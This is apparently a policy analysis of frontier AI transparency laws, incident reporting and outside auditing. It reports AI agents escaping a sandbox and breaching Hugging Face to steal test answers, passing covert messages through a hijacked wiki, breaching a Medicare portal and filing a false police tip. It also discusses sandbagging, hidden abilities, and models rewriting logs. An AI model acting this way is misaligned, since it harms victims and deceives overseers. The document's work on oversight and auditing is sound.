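The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and handles incidents. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a *transparency report* that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

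New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of this text. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is slightly stricter in that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
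|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report |
| Confidential documents | Full Model Report | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| Incident deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
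| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American fines are small, so the leading developers probably worry more about bad publicity. A single California fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and the leading developers earn far more than $500 million.

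### Who can check a redaction

Both state laws let a developer redact its published documents where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

Neither law gives anyone a routine right to read the text that developers redact. The state attorney general, who enforces these duties in court, could demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction, and the published page is unlikely to provide one. New York's new office could probably solve this with a regulation requiring developers to file the unredacted version in confidence.

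The EU's arrangement is better in this respect. Signatories can shorten the public summary "to protect sensitive commercial information" or to keep safeguards effective, but the AI Office can compare it with the Model Report, which it receives with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the US government classified an American developer's hacking tests, the developer might have to withhold the results from the AI Office, which would then lack the evidence most relevant to cyber risk.

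### What system cards say about hacking

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Both state laws allow a developer to use one as its transparency report if it contains the required information.

Two recent disclosures differ in how much detail they give. Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview described the harness, some costs and the number of working Firefox exploits, but withheld the details of unpatched flaws. In its September overview, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra *Critical* on the assumption that the model has the right tools and access. To judge that danger, a reader would need to know which tools, how much access and how often the model succeeded.

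Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the unpatched flaws, but a success rate would help an attacker much less than a description of a flaw. Yet neither state law would have required Anthropic to publish its count of Firefox exploits. The laws require summaries, and a developer that leaves a number out of a summary doesn't have to explain the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes cyberattacks that people supervise, so a developer could say nothing about how much its model helps human hackers, as long as the report isn't misleading.

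### Models that only the company uses

A developer may already be using a model that the public knows nothing about. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such periods, an employee could misuse the model, a spy could steal its weights, or the model could attack someone.

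The state transparency reports come too late for this period, because a developer must publish one only when it *deploys* a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which does not include giving it to an outside tester. The European Model Report is likewise due when the model reaches the market.

California tries to fill the gap with confidential filings. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has a similar rule, but its office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. A developer could use a model internally for six weeks and then release it to the public between two quarterly filings.

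The words "any assessment" create another weakness. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty covers only risk assessments, and no minimum standard applies to them, a company has an incentive to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring developers to follow a framework that describes how they assess internal use, but they write that framework themselves.

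California lets officials pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government, but its clause on sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries. If a company reported in a summary that an unreleased model could attack hardened networks, the state might never tell the federal agencies best able to act. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose one report format for all three regimes. A developer would write a report whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and would have to argue that this was safe. This timing makes more sense than a quarterly schedule, because the risk starts when employees or automated agents get access to the model. Sensitive details about threats from insiders would go only to regulators. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use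 AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

### The Hugging Face breach under state law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model used a zero-day vulnerability to escape the sandbox. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

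Arnold and Llerena conclude that the American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. It has several conditions, and the breach had to meet all of them:

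- *Deception.* The agents broke out of their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
- *Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not inviting an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition.
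- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was a long way from a mass-casualty event.

They argue that this gets the order wrong, because officials often need the facts in a report to tell whether a model deceived anyone. Even a reportable incident would produce very little information. The state forms must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The EU code requires the chain of events, the safeguards that failed, and a root cause analysis, though a developer may fill in missing facts later.

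Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected dangerous behaviour and security failures even if no one has been hurt yet. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem. Regulators would receive more trivial reports, but a short notice takes little effort, and a government should plainly have known about the breach.

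### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required it to, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

The disagreement is about models not yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to developers whose models are already on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model.

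There are two good arguments against applying the exemption to an escaped model. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on another company's servers seems to meet that description, even if the developer meant the test to stay in a sandbox. Second, the code's incident commitment covers a model's "entire lifecycle", although a voluntary code can't extend the Act. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how the exemption applies in such a case.

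The outcome may depend on which models take part. If one is already for sale in the EU, its developer has duties under Article 55 regardless. But if an unreleased model acts alone, its developer could rely on the exemption. That gap would be a problem because developers test hacking ability most aggressively before release.

### Incidents with little or no damage

Another case from 2026 shows how much the rules depend on visible harm. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and used it to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the code's deadlines would apply.

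News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's filing but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI did not report the incident. Euractiv adds that OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, where outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the attempt. Because incident reports are confidential, journalists have to find out from officials whether one exists.

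In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare data portal in June, and the company did not tell the government until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's definition probably did not cover the breach, since it seems to have caused no injury or catastrophic damage, and New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's five-day deadline might apply, but it is unclear how the AI Act treats a breach outside Europe.

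Whatever the answer, a report would have gone to authorities in Sacramento or Brussels. None of the three regimes contains a general duty to notify the victim of an AI model's attack. Data protection laws may require notice if personal data leaks, but a portal's operator needs to know about a break-in even if the agent took nothing, because the operator may have to fix a vulnerability before someone else finds it.

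In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and other coverage report that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it. The incident involved no hacking and did so little damage that it would probably not have been reportable under any of these rules. The delay does show another weakness in the rules, because all three deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. A company with poor monitoring can therefore take two months to notice an attack and still report it on time.

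A better rule would require developers to keep logs of what their agents do on the internet, review them at fixed intervals, and notify anyone whose system an agent entered without permission. An auditor could then compare the reports with the logs.

### Protection for employees

Employees may learn of an incident long before regulators do. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

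SB 53 forbids a developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If the employee goes to court and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

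SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a network engineer who noticed that a test model was sending strange traffic to another company might not. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there also depend on general law.

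The EU code mentions not retaliating against employees who inform the authorities only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". The experts who led the drafting considered existing legal protections inadequate and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

### The Federal Trade Commission and companies' promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the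 FTC has not found that either company broke the law.

A deception case depends on the difference between what a company tells its customers and what it does. Suppose the developer of Kestrel advertises that its test models can't reach the internet, and the FTC finds internal messages about earlier escapes. The agency could treat the statement as deceptive even if no law required the company to isolate its models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also forbid large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks.

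This approach gives officials access to internal records that a transparency report would not contain. But under it, a company that promises less is harder to catch in a lie. Mandatory frameworks reduce that problem by requiring large developers to say something about each subject.

Criminal law is a poorer fit. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly accessed a computer without permission, and no employee told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a former Justice Department official who would not expect charges under current law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. That seems a stronger argument for a duty of care than for a criminal charge, because knowing that an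 accident may happen is different from ordering a break-in.

The White House has so far relied on pressure. Its AI task force warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and it plans an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

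### Security researchers and the missing safe harbour

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security research, examined ten state AI bills, including the four that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Its paper *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reports that the bills don't regulate researchers, but also don't contain a *safe harbour* (a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions) for authorised research done with an AI model.

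The complaint is that the laws may indirectly deprive penetration testers of a useful tool. The laws push developers to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, and a developer that can't tell a criminal from a hired tester may refuse to help either. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The mechanism is plausible, but Disclose.io doesn't measure how many more refusals the laws have caused.

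Whether an authorised test counts as a cyberattack depends on the wording of each bill. A Michigan bill refers to cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model and doesn't mention whether the system's owner agreed. California's wording excludes work that a person directs, but this may not cover an automated scanner that runs unsupervised for hours on an authorised job. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system, so an authorised test can't be one. Disclose.io recommends this definition but points out that it doesn't stop a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

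A safe harbour would need a practical way for testers to prove they are authorised. Developers could check a signed contract or the tester's identity and then relax the safeguards for that job, much as trusted-access programmes already do. The law could protect developers that make these checks in good faith.

### Conflicting duties

Developers complain that governments set different duties for the same model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the new office's costs.

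Most of these differences add paperwork but don't make compliance impossible. A company can meet all the deadlines by following the shortest one. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incidents, if one is adopted.

In the first days after a breach, the engineers who have to stop the attack and preserve evidence must also explain to lawyers why the incident meets one reporting definition but not another. Regulators could agree on a single short notice that gives the date, the model, the systems affected and whether the attack is continuing, then ask for further details separately. Developers could also easily send this notice to the victim.

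## What an outside auditor needs to see

A developer can file a complete report on time and still be wrong about what its model can do. An outside auditor can catch the mistake if the developer allows enough access.

### Five kinds of access

Suppose auditors want to know how well Kestrel, the imagined closed model that can build exploits, can hack. Each kind of access answers some questions and leaves others open:

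- *Queries only.* The auditors send prompts to the product that customers use. If Kestrel writes a working exploit, they have proved that the product can do so. If it refuses, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the request.
- *A version without safeguards.* The auditors can establish that Kestrel is able to take over a particular simulated network with a particular harness. They can't establish what someone with a better harness would get out of it.
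- *Internal records and logs.* The auditors can find out whether the developer published all its hacking tests or only the flattering ones. They can't learn about an ability that nobody tested.
- *Weights.* The auditors can measure how much retraining it takes to strip out the safeguards. They can't show that Kestrel is unable to build a certain kind of exploit, because nobody can read that from the weights.
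- *Staff interviews.* The auditors can learn whether an engineer saw Kestrel break into something outside a formal test. They can't learn how often it would succeed, because a recollection isn't a measurement.

An auditor who can only query Kestrel can therefore prove that it is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the general case. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they may miss one that gets a forbidden answer. Someone who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make such an answer more likely, and can search for failures instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model briefly (*fine-tuning*), which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Auditors need documents too, because they can't learn from the weights what the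 developer trained the model on or what its own testers found.

This argument is strongest for safeguards, where the auditor is looking for rare failures, and weaker for raw hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute learned a lot about Mythos Preview by measuring how often the model succeeded in attacking a simulated network, and it would probably have learned little more from access to the weights.

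### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) extends the argument from the model to the whole company. An audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the developer. The company may have a riskier model in-house, or it may loosen a filter soon after the audit. It may also protect its product well but not its model weights. An audit of OpenAI's public products in early July would have missed the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.

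One proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* so that readers of an audit know how much the audit can rule out. The proposal describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
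| 2 | Months; samples of logs and training data, safety documents, interviews | Cherry-picked results; sloppy practice | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; weights, training data, internal messages | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several teams, unannounced visits, tests of the chips | Small secret training runs; hidden copies without safeguards | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

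Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

The levels are useful mainly because they limit what an auditor may claim. A level 1 auditor who finds nothing can write that a three-week test with queries produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A press release might shorten this to "independent experts found the model safe", a claim the test can't support.

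### A hacking test, step by step

Most of the evidence about hacking comes from tests like this one, which an auditor might run on Kestrel:

1. *Isolate the range.* The auditor builds a network of virtual machines with no route to the internet and records all traffic at its edge.
2. *Turn the safeguards off.* The auditor later repeats the test with them on. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a further test shortly before release, because late training can change the model.
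3. *Fix the tools and the budget.* The auditor gives Kestrel a command line and standard hacking tools, and limits its time and the amount of text it may process. A second run with a larger budget shows whether it was still making progress when it ran out.
4. *Repeat the attempt.* Happe and colleagues point out that a conventional tool has a list of possible actions, while an AI agent may act differently each time. The auditor therefore resets the network and starts again, many times.
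5. *Compare with people.* Experts attack the same network, and the auditor records how long they take.

Testers most often skimp on the last step. For its 32-step range, the AI Security Institute only estimated how long a human would need, which is weaker evidence than a timed attempt. Researchers can go further with a *controlled trial*, in which they give some participants the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. This is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps a novice, which many company thresholds are about, though it takes a lot of participants and time.

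The auditor also has to choose the task well. *Capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a vulnerable machine, are easy to run and score. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may have been trained on published solutions, and that a real attacker doesn't get such a clear objective. Simulated networks are more realistic but usually have no defenders. Easy tests also stop distinguishing between new models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

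### What ten failures prove

Suppose Kestrel attacks the network ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. If *p* is 26 per cent, this is 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent. Ten failures therefore rule out success rates above roughly 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11 per cent of the time.

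More attempts narrow the range. The auditor needs 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. At $50 per attempt, about what the fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost, 299 attempts would cost roughly $15,000. That is cheap for an audit, so the auditor has little reason to stop at ten attempts if the result matters.

Even a low success rate matters, because attackers can repeat their attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Before the test begins, the auditor should decide what success rate would be worrying and use it to calculate how many attempts to run.

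Reported successes also need an uncertainty range. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which implies a rate of at least 78 per cent on the network and settings tested.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. If a tool in the harness is broken, Kestrel may fail 299 times for the same trivial reason. Searches for jailbreaks fit the assumption even less well, because a new tester may have an idea that earlier testers never had. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Amazon reported its much narrower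 bypass two days after the release. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one.

### When the model doesn't try

A test measures a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. Suppose Kestrel's developer has trained it to be cautious about hacking. Kestrel might abandon an attack that was working, or describe an obstacle that doesn't exist, instead of openly refusing the auditor's task. The auditor may then wrongly conclude that Kestrel can't carry out the attack.

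An auditor can check whether a model is holding back in evaluations by presenting the same tasks once as an evaluation and once as routine paid work for a client. If Kestrel completed 10 per cent of the tasks in the evaluation and 16 per cent as client work, it may have been holding back in the evaluation, but in a short test the difference could also be chance.

Ten attempts are far too few to tell the two apart. The auditor would need around 490 independent graded items under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 10 and 16 per cent.

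Auditors can also use fine-tuning to check whether a model is hiding an ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the ability without the password. A model that had learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to retrain, but the result is still a good reason to let auditors fine-tune the model, even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues expect level 2 auditors to have some access to the model's internals and to look for deliberate underperformance.

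The developer could also cheat by giving auditors a weaker model than the one it releases. At level 2, auditors check for this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models.

### Logs that the model can't rewrite

Auditors learn what happened in a test mostly from logs, and a log is evidence only if the system under audit can't alter it. This matters more for Kestrel than for an ordinary program, since breaking into servers and hiding its activity are among the skills the auditor is testing. If Kestrel can run commands on the machine that stores the log, a log that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

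A better arrangement is to send each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rebuild every link after the change. To make this detectable, the machine regularly sends the latest hash to the auditor, who can later check that the entries up to that point still produce the same hash.

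Hashes can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. Auditors can look for these omissions by comparing the log with an independent record, such as network traffic or computing time. If the chips were busy for 1,000 hours and the log accounts for 700, somebody has to explain the other 300. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across all of a company's infrastructure for level 4. That seems too late for hacking tests, where a separate logging machine is cheap and the model could plausibly attack the log.

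### Thirty days of customers' data

Logs of real customers' activity are harder to justify than logs of tests. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate jailbreaks, but admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

A bank that uses Fable to look for bugs sends it source code, and the answers may describe flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet. A log of those exchanges is then worth stealing because it lists the bank's weak points. The risk grows the longer Anthropic keeps the log and the more people can read it.

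For an auditor, though, 30 days of records is short. If auditors visited twice a year, as in the example schedule for Kestrel, they would see about a sixth of the usage. Records of a misuse campaign that ended in March would be gone by June. Anthropic took two months to detect the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. If it took as long to discover misuse of Fable, the relevant conversations might no longer exist.

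It would be better to audit soon after the events than to keep everything for a year, which would solve the auditor's problem but reduce every honest customer's privacy. An auditor could draw a random sample every month, and the developer could delete conversations on time unless its classifiers had flagged them, and keep those longer. This would miss misuse that neither the classifiers nor the sample caught. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Confidential computing, which processes data inside sealed hardware, might allow an analysis without anyone reading the conversations.

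### The cost of another person with access

An attacker can steal the password of anyone who has access to a dangerous model. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 10 per cent with 20 people and about 39 per cent with 100.

Attackers target the organisations that evaluate AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information and treated both as near misses.

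*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that a company's own auditors can offer only limited assurance if they have too little access, but that wider access to the weights increases the risk of theft or misuse. Governance documents carry a much lower security risk, so a company has little reason to withhold them.

How much risk auditors add depends a good deal on where they work. If 200 employees can already use a model internally, six auditors on company laptops increase the number of accounts by only 3 per cent. Sending the weights to an outside organisation creates a second place to steal them from, on a separate network where staff may make their own security mistakes. Most hacking tests don't require this, since auditors can run and even fine-tune the model on the developer's machines.

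### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to criticise the company that granted it. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators currently depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From level 3 upwards, funding for the audit would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

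Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

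Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

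METR's record gives some support to both sides. In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, judging that part of an Anthropic risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results for that review. Outsiders couldn't have examined the survey so closely from the published report.

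METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. None of these reviews was about hacking, but an auditor of hacking tests would face the same pressures.

Redaction is a weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. For an earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which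 covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reports almost no hidden redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

METR can expose problems at Anthropic, but it can't force the company to fix them or to keep giving METR access. It is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator, though its findings are valuable.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require such access. In September 2026 he proposed that every frontier company permanently host outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors regulators embed in large banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the plan, the government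 could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Comparing the current arrangement to bank supervision makes it look more independent than it is. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, and a bank can't make them leave. METR's researchers are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related objection in September. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to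 the public, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk doesn't resolve these objections, because the largest companies may share an interest in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The charge is more convincing for a limit on the pace of development, which could protect whoever is ahead when it starts, than for audits. The large developers covered by the California and New York laws could easily afford a level 2 audit at $1 million. A small start-up would feel the expense much more, so a law would need either a revenue threshold like the ones in those laws or public money for small developers.

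*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) doubts that audits can do much yet, because companies seldom make safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Hacking is an easier subject for an audit. An auditor can check the claim "Kestrel failed to take over this network in 299 attempts with this harness", but would need a definition of "significantly" to check "Kestrel does not significantly help attackers".

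The risk of capture in the audit provisions depends largely on who appoints the evaluators. If Anthropic chooses METR, pays for its computing and can end the arrangement, critics who warn of capture will have a point, even if METR is honest. Congress could instead have a public body assign evaluators, fund them from a levy on all large developers and forbid companies to dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

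## When to disclose a vulnerability and when to withhold it

An outside auditor who tests a model's hacking ability may find flaws in other people's software, and the model's developer may know of many more. Somebody has to decide who hears about each flaw and when, and the people who depend on the software usually have no say.

### Full, coordinated and no disclosure

Under *full disclosure*, the finder of a flaw publishes all the details immediately. Users can then protect themselves, for instance by switching the program off, but attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. Many researchers favoured this in the 1990s because software companies ignored private reports or threatened to sue. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Under *no disclosure*, the finder keeps the flaw secret, uses it or sells it.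 A finder who publishes must also decide whether to include a working exploit.

The disclosure deadline is meant to make the maker release a patch quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products from any company, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch after 90 days, the team normally publishes immediately. It allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

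In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Suppose it reports a flaw in a video decoder on January 1. The public learns that the decoder has a flaw by about January 8. If the maker releases a patch on March 1, Project Zero publishes the technical details on March 31. If there is no patch, it publishes them on April 1.

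The early notice mainly helps companies that build the decoder into their own products, such as phone makers. They often take months to pass a patch on to their customers, and now they can prepare for it. Attackers also learn which product has a flaw, but nothing more specific, and they could already assume that any large product has undiscovered flaws.

CISA acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, if a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch.

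### How the US government decides

Governments also find and buy zero-days. The United States decides what to do with its own through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP), in which "equities" means the interests of the different agencies. The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) describes its release as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency.

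Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in a popular office router. The charter lays down these steps:

1. The NSA submits the flaw to the secretariat of the process, which the NSA also runs. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
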